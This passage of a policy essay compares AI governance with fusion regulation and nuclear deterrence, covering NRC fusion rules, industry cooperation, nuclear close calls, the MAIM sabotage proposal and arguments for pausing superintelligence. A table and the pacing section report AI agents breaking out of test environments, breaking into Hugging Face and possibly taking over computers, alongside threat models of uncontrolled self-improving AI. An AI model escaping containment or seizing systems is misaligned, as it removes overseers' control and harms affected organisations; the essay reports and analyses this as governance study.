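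The commissioners unanimously chose the by-product rules, which fusion developers had lobbied for, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes First Dedicated Regulatory Framework for Commercial Fusion Machines*. Commissioner Annie Caputo called these rules "logical, efficient, safe, and consistent with the proposed systems' low level of risk", as quoted in Hogan Lovells' *NRC Commissioners Vote on Regulatory Framework for Fusion*. Clark (2023) sent the decision to the staff on 13 April in *Staff Requirements*. Under the decision, if a future design had hazards "sufficiently beyond" those of near-term machines, the staff should tell the commissioners and recommend what to do.

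Licensing a fusion machine involves much less review than licensing a fission reactor. An applicant has to describe the machine, how staff will be trained, the radiation protection and how radioactive material will be tracked. Reviewers check those arrangements, but they do not independently confirm the design of the whole plant as they would for a fission reactor. They can still attach conditions to the licence if they have concerns.

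States can also issue fusion licences, which they cannot do for fission reactors. By the end of 2025, 40 states had agreements with the NRC to regulate radioactive materials. On 9 June 2026, Tennessee became the first state with its own fusion rules (World Nuclear News, *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations*, 2026). The developer Type One Energy had applied in January for a licence connected with a 400-megawatt plant on the site of an old fossil-fuel power station near Oak Ridge, and could start building in 2028.

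Congress wrote the NRC's choice into law in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which treats fusion machines as a kind of particle accelerator. The NRC published its proposed rule in February 2026 and took comments until late May. It had planned to finish in October 2026, but CATF does not expect a final rule until 2027, and the legal deadline is the end of that year. Until the rule is final, the NRC and the states will decide case by case, relying on their experience with accelerators and other radiation machines.

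Britain took a similar course. Under the Energy Act 2023, a fusion plant does not need the nuclear site licence that a fission plant must have. In England, the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive will oversee fusion plants instead of the specialist nuclear regulator.

### Regulating by hazard

Both countries reasoned that rules should depend on a machine's hazards, and that fusion shouldn't be regulated like fission just because both are called "nuclear". The NRC defines "near-term" fusion machines by their hazards rather than by a date. These machines cannot have a runaway reaction or overheat dangerously after shutdown, and any credible accident should expose people outside the facility to only a low dose of radiation.

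This is a sensible test, but the commissioners applied it to fusion as a class, whereas the staff's hybrid would have applied it to each machine. Before the decision, the NRC had warned in slides that larger, higher-hazard commercial plants "may require a different framework" (NRC). Commissioner Wright (2023) wanted the staff to come back to the commission if a design lacked any of six listed characteristics. The final instruction was vaguer because it did not define "sufficiently beyond". Now that Congress has classified all fusion machines together, moving a dangerous design to stricter rules might require a new law.

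Supporters can reply that the by-product rules already account for the hazard by placing more requirements on machines with more tritium. States have used compatible rules to oversee laboratory fusion machines safely for more than 25 years. *The Fusion Framework: Foundational, Not Final*, a comment on the NRC's proposal from the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group, calls the by-product approach the most sensible near-term solution. The laboratory record is only modest evidence about plants holding a hundred times as much tritium, but it is better evidence about fusion than anything people could learn by perfecting fission.

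Regulating fusion by its hazards also requires knowing what they are, and much of that information comes from companies that haven't finished their designs. Regulators therefore need to be willing to change their minds. Tennessee's example is a little worrying, because the head of the department that licenses fusion machines there said the new rules supercharge "our reputation as the global hub for nuclear innovation". Regulating an industry conflicts with promoting it, and Japan separated the two jobs after Fukushima.

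For AI, the same principle would mean setting requirements by what a system can do and what it has access to. Regulators would find this harder than the NRC did, because they can use a known quantity of tritium to calculate the dose from a leak, but they can't use a model's size to work out how much damage it could do.

### Are fusion companies racing?

Fusion developers also offer evidence on whether companies pursuing a powerful technology must race. In *Racing Towards Fusion and AI*, Heninger (2025), who worked in the fusion industry before moving to AI policy, sees similar incentives in the two industries. Each has roughly ten major players, needs about a billion dollars to build something impressive, and could change the world economy. Yet AI companies talk about beating each other, while most of the fusion companies he knows cooperate.

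His best example is a superconducting tape developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It allows magnetic fields twice as strong as those planned for ITER, which cuts the reactor's volume to about an eighth and makes it affordable for private investors. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the company that grew out of the MIT group, supplies the tape to its competitors. One of them, Realta Fusion, used it in an experiment with the University of Wisconsin before Commonwealth used it in an experiment of its own.

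Heninger traces this habit to 1969, when Soviet scientists invited British colleagues to Moscow to measure the temperature in a Soviet fusion machine for themselves. Fusion researchers kept working together through the Cold War, and ITER grew out of that cooperation. He concludes that an industry collectively chooses whether to race, and that incentives alone do not force it to.

Several readers disagreed in the comments. One, mishka, pointed out that AI researchers had also been cooperative until OpenAI's language model GPT-3 convinced them that the technology worked. Fusion has had no such moment. Heninger replied that even after Commonwealth's first machine produces more than five times the energy used to heat its fuel, he expects the company to still be supplying tape to at least three other start-ups, or planning to. He would predict the same after the company starts selling electricity.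 This is a fair test, but its result is not yet known.

Another reader, bhishma, argued that an AI system that could improve itself might put its owner permanently ahead, whereas fusion would mainly replace other sources of energy. AnthonyC added that a fusion company could build its first plant five years after a competitor and still do well, since people have to design, approve and build every plant. Heninger replied that very cheap energy could transform society as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows whether AI will improve itself quickly enough to create such a lead. He also suggested that the race would be very different if the leading companies credibly promised to help the others catch up. AnthonyC doubted that they could make such a promise credible.

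The fusion example is also less clear than Heninger suggests. He writes mostly about companies with roots in universities and national laboratories, and sets aside those that keep trade secrets, so his sample leans towards cooperative companies. Incentives may also explain some of Commonwealth's generosity. He repeats an unconfirmed rumour that it sells the tape at or below cost in exchange for shares in the buyers. Someone at Commonwealth also told him that if a rival's design worked better, the company would "probably buy them".

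So an industry with a lot at stake can cooperate, at least while no one is close to winning. That counts against the claim that racing is inevitable. This example is less useful to AI companies, because they already have products to sell and believe that being first matters much more.

### Containment as part of the job

In a 2014 essay for the website Edge, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, observed that fusion researchers treat containment as an intrinsic part of their field. He wanted AI researchers to treat safety the same way, and to change their goal from building intelligence to building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values.

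Fusion researchers can't build a power plant without containment, so they have their own reason to work on it. AI researchers may lack this advantage. They have a similar reason to solve some safety problems, because a model that ignores its instructions is of little use to customers. But a model that usually behaves well and occasionally deceives its users could still sell, as could one that is dangerous only when misused.

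Fusion plants must also contain their tritium, and this second kind of containment is closer to this case. A plant could generate electricity while leaking tritium, so the need to make fusion work does not guarantee that operators will prevent leaks. Regulators set dose limits for that reason. Russell's proposal could change what AI researchers aim for, but companies would still need outside rules for dangers that don't stop a product from working.

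## Has nuclear deterrence been safe, and would it restrain rival AI powers?

A government can fine a company or close a power plant, but nobody has that power over a state with nuclear weapons. These states restrain one another mainly through deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening a response that would make it not worth doing. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki. Many people credit deterrence, while others think luck played a large part. Who is right matters for AI because Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a related arrangement for superintelligence.

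### How mutual assured destruction works

By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. But a country that could wipe out its rival's weapons in a surprise attack might still be tempted to try, so mutual assured destruction (MAD) also requires second-strike forces, which would survive such an attack and could still devastate the attacker. Submarines are the most secure because they hide in the ocean. Mobile launchers and hardened silos are easier to find or hit, but an attacker could not count on destroying them all.

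*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a formula. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the probability that the strike disarms the victim, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the strike itself. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, any prize worth more than about 12 justifies it. If the chance is 10 percent, the prize has to be worth more than 910, or nine times the damage from retaliation. Hidden submarines deter an attack by pushing π towards zero.

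They also give leaders time, since a president whose submarines are safe does not have to act on a radar signal. But both superpowers kept the option of launching their land-based missiles before incoming warheads could destroy them, which left half an hour at most to check a warning and decide whether to launch.

### Five close calls

On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of nearly 4 megatons each. One came down by parachute and completed most of its arming steps. A government safety engineer later wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Some weapons engineers reply that the switch was designed to do that and worked. The second bomb hit the ground at high speed, and its switch appeared to be in the "armed" position. Investigators attributed the switch's position to the impact, and the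 bomb had not completed the other arming steps.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, on 27 October 1962, the US Navy dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled that the exhausted captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and that Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on the submarine, helped calm him. Other Soviet submariners doubted that the captain came so close to firing. By Arkhipov's own account, the worst moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it and the captain thought that war had begun.

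On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. Someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live system. Accounts differ on how that happened, and on whether a night-time call to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, came during this alarm or another in June 1980.

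On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the false alarm. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, is cautious about the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, because other officers would have had to assess the warning and would probably have waited for radar confirmation.

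On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway that resembled an American submarine missile. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the message never reached the radar crew. President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase that would let him authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes, officers saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Some analysts call the incident the most dangerous moment since the Cold War, while others suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated it for political effect.

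In the three false alarms, people checked the warning against other evidence before acting on it. At Goldsboro, a switch worked, and on B-59, Arkhipov intervened, at least by Orlov's account. The outcomes therefore depended partly on safeguards and partly on luck, since nobody had planned for Arkhipov to be on that submarine. These are only the publicly known cases, and much of the Russian and Chinese record remains secret.

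### What can 81 quiet years tell us?

If the probability of nuclear war is p every year, the probability of getting through 81 years without one is (1 − p)^81.

| Chance of nuclear war per year | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 3.6% | 5% |

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war is therefore unsurprising if the risk is 1 percent a year, and not very surprising if it is 2 percent. By the usual statistical standard, the record is strong evidence only against rates above about 3.6 percent. It does favour lower rates somewhat. Someone who began by thinking 0.1 percent and 1 percent equally likely should now think the lower figure about twice as likely. Over the next 81 years, the chance of a nuclear war would be about 8 percent at the lower rate and 56 percent at the higher one.

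The risk varied from year to year. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If the lower figure was right, those two weeks carried about as much risk as 40 years at 1 percent a year.

The five close calls help only a little in estimating the risk. If each had a one in 20 chance of leading to nuclear war, there would still be a 77 percent chance that all five would end without one. Together they would add the equivalent of about 0.3 percentage points to the annual risk. Nobody knows whether one in 20 is right for any of them, and the historical disputes are largely about that.

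The record of years without nuclear war is also biased, because only survivors can look back on it. If every nuclear war killed everyone, survivors would always find a peaceful record, however dangerous the world had been. But most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors. If one in ten left none, and the risk of war were 1 percent a year, the bias would raise the chance that people looking back today would find 81 years without nuclear war only from 44 to 47 percent. The effect is therefore small for nuclear war in general, but it is a good reason not to treat humanity's survival as evidence that a war with no survivors was unlikely.

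### Fewer weapons and better locks

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted about 12,200 at the start of 2025, including some waiting to be dismantled. Arms control treaties account for part of the fall. Fewer warheads mean fewer chances of an accident, but SIPRI estimated that about 2,100 were still on high alert, and China's arsenal has been growing.

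The weapons are also harder to set off by accident or without permission. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American weapons in Europe, where allied troops guarded some of the bombs. The locks stop anyone from arming a weapon until a higher authority releases the code. Later American designs added parts that fail safely in a fire and explosives much harder to set off by accident. These measures deal with crashes, theft and rogue officers, but they would not help if a president released the codes because of a false alarm.

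Rivals have a reason to share the technology for locking nuclear weapons, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. In a 2024 study, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when the United States shared it with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. As Hatz summarises the study, sharing depended on trust and on how complex the technology was. A country can share a simple idea by describing it, and in December 1962 a Pentagon official explained the principle of permissive action links in a public speech. More complex devices require engineers from both sides to work together, which risks revealing how each side's weapons work. In the 1990s the United States reportedly turned down Chinese requests for help with such locks.

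Ding applies this to proposals for "permissive action links for AI". The principle of a safety measure, such as an emergency stop for a training run, would be easy to share, but sharing a method that works only on a particular model might require a company to show a rival how that model is built.

### Sagan against Waltz

In a 1981 paper subtitled *More May Be Better*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely. In his view, a government can easily misjudge how a conventional war will go, but the damage nuclear retaliation would do to its cities is obvious. It therefore doesn't need to be wise or well informed to behave cautiously, and a few weapons that might survive an attack are enough to deter a much stronger rival.

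Scott Sagan of Stanford University objected that the organisations handling the weapons follow their own routines and interests. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used Charles Perrow's theory of accidents to study American nuclear forces. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots believed war had started and prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

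Sagan also found that safety measures could create new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber circling over its radar station at Thule in Greenland to report whether the Soviets had destroyed the station. In 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders in the United States would have lost contact with both the station and the bomber, which is what they expected to see in a Soviet attack.

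Waltz replied that none of these accidents had led to war, and that leaders who fear retaliation look for reasons not to launch. Kennedy and Khrushchev did that in 1962, but neither knew what was happening on B-59. Waltz explains well why leaders don't choose nuclear war, but Sagan's evidence concerns events that no leader chose. Both could be right if deterrence prevents most wars but still carries a risk of accidental war every year.

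### The proposal for AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps by finding a way to disarm their nuclear forces, and that a country that lost control of it could endanger everyone. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage such a project before either could happen.

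The trigger is a "destabilizing" AI project, meaning one that seeks dominance or risks a loss of control. The clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. A state could respond first by spying and covertly degrading a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks, and then bomb data centres. The most severe steps include attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

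The three think this could be stable because AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point to data centres that are too large and hot to hide underground easily, poor security at most AI companies, and fragile chip supply chains. If each country knows its rival can wreck a bid for dominance, neither should expect its own bid to succeed. Governments could strengthen the arrangement by explaining the ladder to each other, building data centres far from cities, allowing inspections, and not fortifying their projects. Hendrycks and his colleagues say they are describing pressures that states already face, not calling for attacks.

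Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reply that nuclear deterrence relied on conditions that AI lacks. The three most important in this dispute are that each side can see the threat, knows which act would bring a response, and expects that response to succeed.

### Could rivals see the danger coming?

Radar and satellites can detect a missile attack within minutes. In 1949 American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test, but some officials still did not believe that the Soviets had the bomb. The Modern War Institute at West Point points out that the first run of a superintelligence will probably leave nothing like that debris. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could sincerely disagree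 about who is ahead.

Foreign spies could count chips and data centres, but these may be poor guides to AI progress. Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The Chinese company's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because better algorithms had reduced the computing it needed. A government could miss such a breakthrough. It could also mistake a stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence when the owner only wanted to offer cloud services.

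Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They also think the threat of sabotage would push rivals to accept inspections. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that this is circular. A state needs to see its rival's project before it can credibly threaten to punish a violation, but it is supposed to use that threat to get access to the project. The state could instead threaten other targets until its rival gave it access, but that would be blackmail on a scale that governments might resist by force.

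Errors matter more here than they do under MAD. Suppose that intelligence agencies have a 1 percent chance each month of wrongly concluding that a rival has started a recursion. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45 percent

Petrov's superiors could wait because the Soviet Union would still have had weapons left after an attack. A government that believes it will be helpless once its rival succeeds has a strong reason not to wait. Corrupting a training run by mistake would usually do less damage than a mistaken nuclear strike, but the victim would then have to decide how to respond.

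### Is there a clear line?

A country knows when somebody has attacked it with nuclear weapons. But AI research becomes automated gradually, so a developer could advance in steps that each look too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing". A ban on hydrogen bomb tests would have avoided this problem in 1949, because a test either happens or does not.

Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as the red line. He expects the resulting cycle of AI improving AI to take at least months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. MIRI objects that the cycle could go faster, and that the systems needed to run it would already exist by the time it began. Developers might also create those systems without trying to, since a model trained to be a better programmer will probably be better at AI research too.

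Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. This is true, but the comparison is too favourable to their argument, because the United States could assess the damage to its grid before retaliating, while a state practising MAIM has to judge a threat that has not yet done any damage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to clarify the line through talks and, if talks fail, through mild sabotage that serves as a warning. That might succeed between governments that already understood the escalation ladder. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM works only if the important people on both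 sides already believe in it, and there will always be some who do not.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees little sign that they do. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and most reports suggest Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

### Would the sabotage work?

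The effect of sabotage is less certain than that of nuclear retaliation, which an attacker under MAD knows will be devastating. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11 percent of a developer's chips, a six-month job would take less than seven months, but if it disabled 80 percent, the job would take two and a half years. The delay therefore depends on how much of the hardware an attacker can reach. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

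The threat of sabotage might not deter a country even if the sabotage would succeed. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argued that a country which stops its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well continue and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined government might continue, but say that MAIM would still help. The government would have to spend money on protecting its project, it might choose less risky methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way of slowing a rival down, but a weaker defence of deterrence, which is supposed to make the attack unnecessary.

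They also reject the test itself, because MAD relies on retaliation after an attack and MAIM relies on preemption. They therefore think it doesn't matter whether a state's forces would survive a first strike or whether anyone can identify the saboteur. Mazarr considers the reliance on preemption the main problem. The Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, and MAIM would make striking first the normal response to a threat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar conclusion from its model. If the winner of the race dominates completely, the loser cannot retaliate, so the threat of retaliation that makes nuclear powers hesitate disappears.

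Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but the results of the 2025 bombing are not encouraging. The strikes destroyed equipment, but inspectors then lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. MAIM would need such monitoring to continue after a strike. Unlike Iran, China and the United States also have nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and Wildeford and Delaney note that an American policy review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack.

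### Resilience instead of vulnerability

Some critics would keep the threat of sabotage but change what triggers it. MIRI suggests basing the trigger on chip factories and large concentrations of compute, which developers need long before they can automate research. This would make monitoring and sabotage more practical, but it would also delay some of AI's benefits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers the stability of such a regime uncertain, and notes that governments could get better at both monitoring and sabotage.

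Mazarr would drop the threat and proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up with each other technically, and make their data centres and infrastructure hard to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War to argue for resilience. Both would protect and disperse what MAIM would deliberately leave exposed.

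The choice depends mostly on how suddenly superintelligence could arrive. Mazarr expects many uneven steps over a long period, with no single moment at which one country could disarm the others. If he is right, a country that falls slightly behind can recover, and threatening war to avoid falling behind would be reckless. If AI that improves itself could turn a lead of a few months into permanent dominance, resilient data centres would not help the country that came second, and they would make the leader's project harder to stop.

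Existing nuclear weapons may reduce the pressure in either case. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find hidden submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence, but Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The Modern War Institute adds that AI would also help hide submarines, for instance by running underwater drones that imitate them. If second-strike forces survive, the country that loses the race can still deter an attack, and it has less reason to start a war to prevent one. Those forces would not protect anyone from a superintelligence that its makers could not control, because the threat of retaliation might not deter such a system.

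## Does imperfect control of nuclear technology mean that AI should wait?

After 81 years, governments still rely on threats, incomplete inspections and some luck to prevent nuclear war. According to the mastery argument, people with that record should not move on to superintelligence yet. Parts of the argument appear in many places. In January 2026, for example, Dario Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive enormous power, and that it was "deeply unclear" whether its institutions were mature enough to wield it, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Written out in full, the argument runs:

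1. People have had nuclear technology for about eighty years and have not mastered it.
2. Superintelligence would be at least as dangerous, and at least as hard to master.
3. People who have failed to master one dangerous technology will probably fail with another that is at least as hard.
4. Nobody should build something that could cause an irreversible catastrophe if people will probably fail to master it.
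5. Therefore, nobody should build superintelligence yet.

The word "yet" does not specify what would end the wait. If the nuclear record is only evidence of how well people handle dangerous technology, better evidence could replace it. We would probably learn more about AI from ten years of keeping ordinary AI models under control than from a disarmament treaty. But if mastering nuclear weapons is a condition people must meet first, AI has to wait for the nine nuclear-armed governments to solve a problem that has little to do with software. The first reading is much easier to defend, and it makes premise 3 a prediction that may hold for only some kinds of mastery.

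### Four meanings of "mastered"

| Meaning | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how it works | Designers can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it | Nobody can calculate what a model will do after more training |
| Making it reliable | Three major power-reactor accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years | Agents have broken out of test environments and attacked other companies |
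| Controlling who has it | Nine countries have the bomb | A few companies lead, but anyone can copy weights that a developer releases |
| Controlling how people use it | No use in war since 1945, but nobody can overrule a nuclear-armed government | Companies can restrict their own customers, but not people who run copies |

If mastery means understanding, premise 1 is mostly false. Physicists understood fission well by 1945, although the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb later made a serious mistake about lithium. The nuclear record therefore gives no reason to expect a failure of understanding. But it does give reason to worry about control, because people struggled to control nuclear weapons even with a good theory, and they have no comparable theory of AI. Xerxes, a Google DeepMind researcher quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wrote that researchers can test whether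 an AI behaves well, but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

Reliability gives the argument even less support, because reactor engineers did improve it by learning from accidents. Their success suggests that AI developers could do the same if the early failures are small enough to survive. Amodei hopes for something like this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls his view the "operational excellence" theory and agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with present systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence.

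The argument is stronger when it concerns control over who has the technology. Governments limited the number of nuclear powers partly because bomb material is hard to make and most countries did not want a bomb, and neither advantage carries over well to AI.

The argument for waiting is most persuasive about control over use. After eighty years of effort, the decision to use nuclear weapons still rests with a few leaders. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it would give people, whether or not it escaped their control. Even if an AI system always obeyed orders, it would still matter who gave them, as it does with a reliable warhead. But control over use is also the hardest condition to meet, because no experiment can show that future governments will use a weapon wisely. A requirement for proof may therefore never be met.

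Accepting premise 1 because of missiles doesn't imply that engineers can't make AI reliable. The failure to disarm is weak evidence about whether a company can train an honest model, and much stronger evidence about whether governments would use one well.

### Stop, slow down or prepare to fail

People who share the worry behind this argument disagree about what to do. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes one signatory, Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on arms control in the Obama White House. He said that nobody should release such a technology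 until its developers and funders know that it cannot escape human control.

Like the mastery argument, the statement puts control before the next step, but it doesn't require nuclear technology to be mastered first, so its conditions could be met in a world still full of warheads. Its requirements mainly concern understanding and reliability, so scientists could meet the first condition without settling who would command the system. It also doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be or who would enforce the ban.

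The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, asks for much less. By the next day it had 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

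The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter asks for the ability to slow down, without asking anyone to do so now. Danny Sawyer of Google signed it even though he thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but it doesn't show how many want to slow down now. By a count that thezvi reproduces, the signatories were only about 4 percent of the staff at the three companies with the most signatures.

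In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) calls for a slowdown now. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved in ways that would be far more dangerous in a more capable system. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over large numbers of computers across the internet. He wants, roughly in this order, outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

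Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argues that researchers can now learn a great deal, so "an extra year or two" of work on alignment (making models act as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. That is a better account of how to use the time than opponents of the hydrogen bomb offered in 1949. But he wants companies to keep training models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

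Others expect control to fail and want to limit the damage. Klyman and Piliero do not think anyone can stop powerful models from spreading, so they want governments to agree on rules for their own behaviour instead. They cite as a precedent the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted how ships manoeuvred near each other but did not limit the ships themselves. A version for AI could require governments to warn each other about dangerous incidents or large training runs.

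Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the drawbacks. They would still prepare for a slowdown, and develop technology that helps society withstand and recover from disruption by AI. If automated research crossed a danger threshold, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

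Preparing for failure makes sense whether or not anyone slows down, and it would help against cyberattacks and many accidents. It can't replace prevention if the worst outcome is extinction, because nobody would be left to recover.

### Is partial control enough?

One objection is that partial control may be enough. Control of nuclear technology has always been partial, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

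The best reply is that eighty years without nuclear war is too short a record to show this, since it would be unsurprising even if the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent a year. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), an essay for the venture capital firm a16z, mentions the eighty years but warns that people may not be able to repeat the experiment with AI, and may not even have succeeded with nuclear weapons.

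Partial control also worked under helpful conditions. Officers had time to check several false alarms, leaders feared for their own lives, and most nuclear wars would have left survivors. The objection refutes the demand for perfect control of every dangerous technology, but it is much weaker against the view that a single failure with superintelligence could be final.

### Has any technology met this standard?

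People would have very few inventions if each had first needed proof that it could be controlled. They adopted cars without waiting for safe ones, and cars kill more than a million people a year. Engineers built reactors before they had good estimates of how often cores would melt.

Premise 4 avoids most of this objection because it covers only irreversible catastrophes. Nate Soares of MIRI writes, in comments that thezvi reproduces, that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 percent and others put it above 90 percent. He says that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, officials would close it at once.

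The comparison is fair about how much risk people normally accept, but closing a bridge is easier than stopping AI, because one authority can do it and drivers can take another route. Engineers can also inspect a bridge's steel, while the estimates for AI are personal judgements with no record of failures behind them. Still, a company that can't say whether the risk is 2 percent or 90 percent has not shown that it is low. The "affirmative safety" that Wasil and colleagues recommend would be a more workable standard than proof of complete control, because developers would have to limit the risk but not eliminate it. Amodei accepts that the risk will never be zero and says that good choices can make it "very small", but he would still have to show that they had done so.

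### What does waiting cost?

Delaying AI also harms people if it delays cures. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

A rough calculation shows how much safety a delay would have to buy. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, so each year of delay costs 30 million lives. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the chance of everyone dying by more than

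30 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37 percentage points

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, estimates a 10 to 20 percent chance that advanced AI will end humanity within thirty years, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). If the chance is 10 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes about one twenty-seventh of the risk. If the chance is 0.1 percent, no delay can be worthwhile. This calculation ignores future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for delay. It also assumes that people use the time well, but a pause could raise the risk if it let a careless developer take the lead.

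Supporters of the proposed ban say that most of the benefits do not require superintelligence, and that companies could keep building controllable tools for medicine, energy and education. If such tools could prevent half as many deaths as superintelligence, the threshold in the calculation would fall by half. This is a good reply if the tools are enough, but nobody knows whether they are. A system able to cure most diseases may need many of the abilities that make superintelligence dangerous. The history of nuclear reactors is also a warning, because strict rules may have kept some countries burning coal.

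### A rival will not wait

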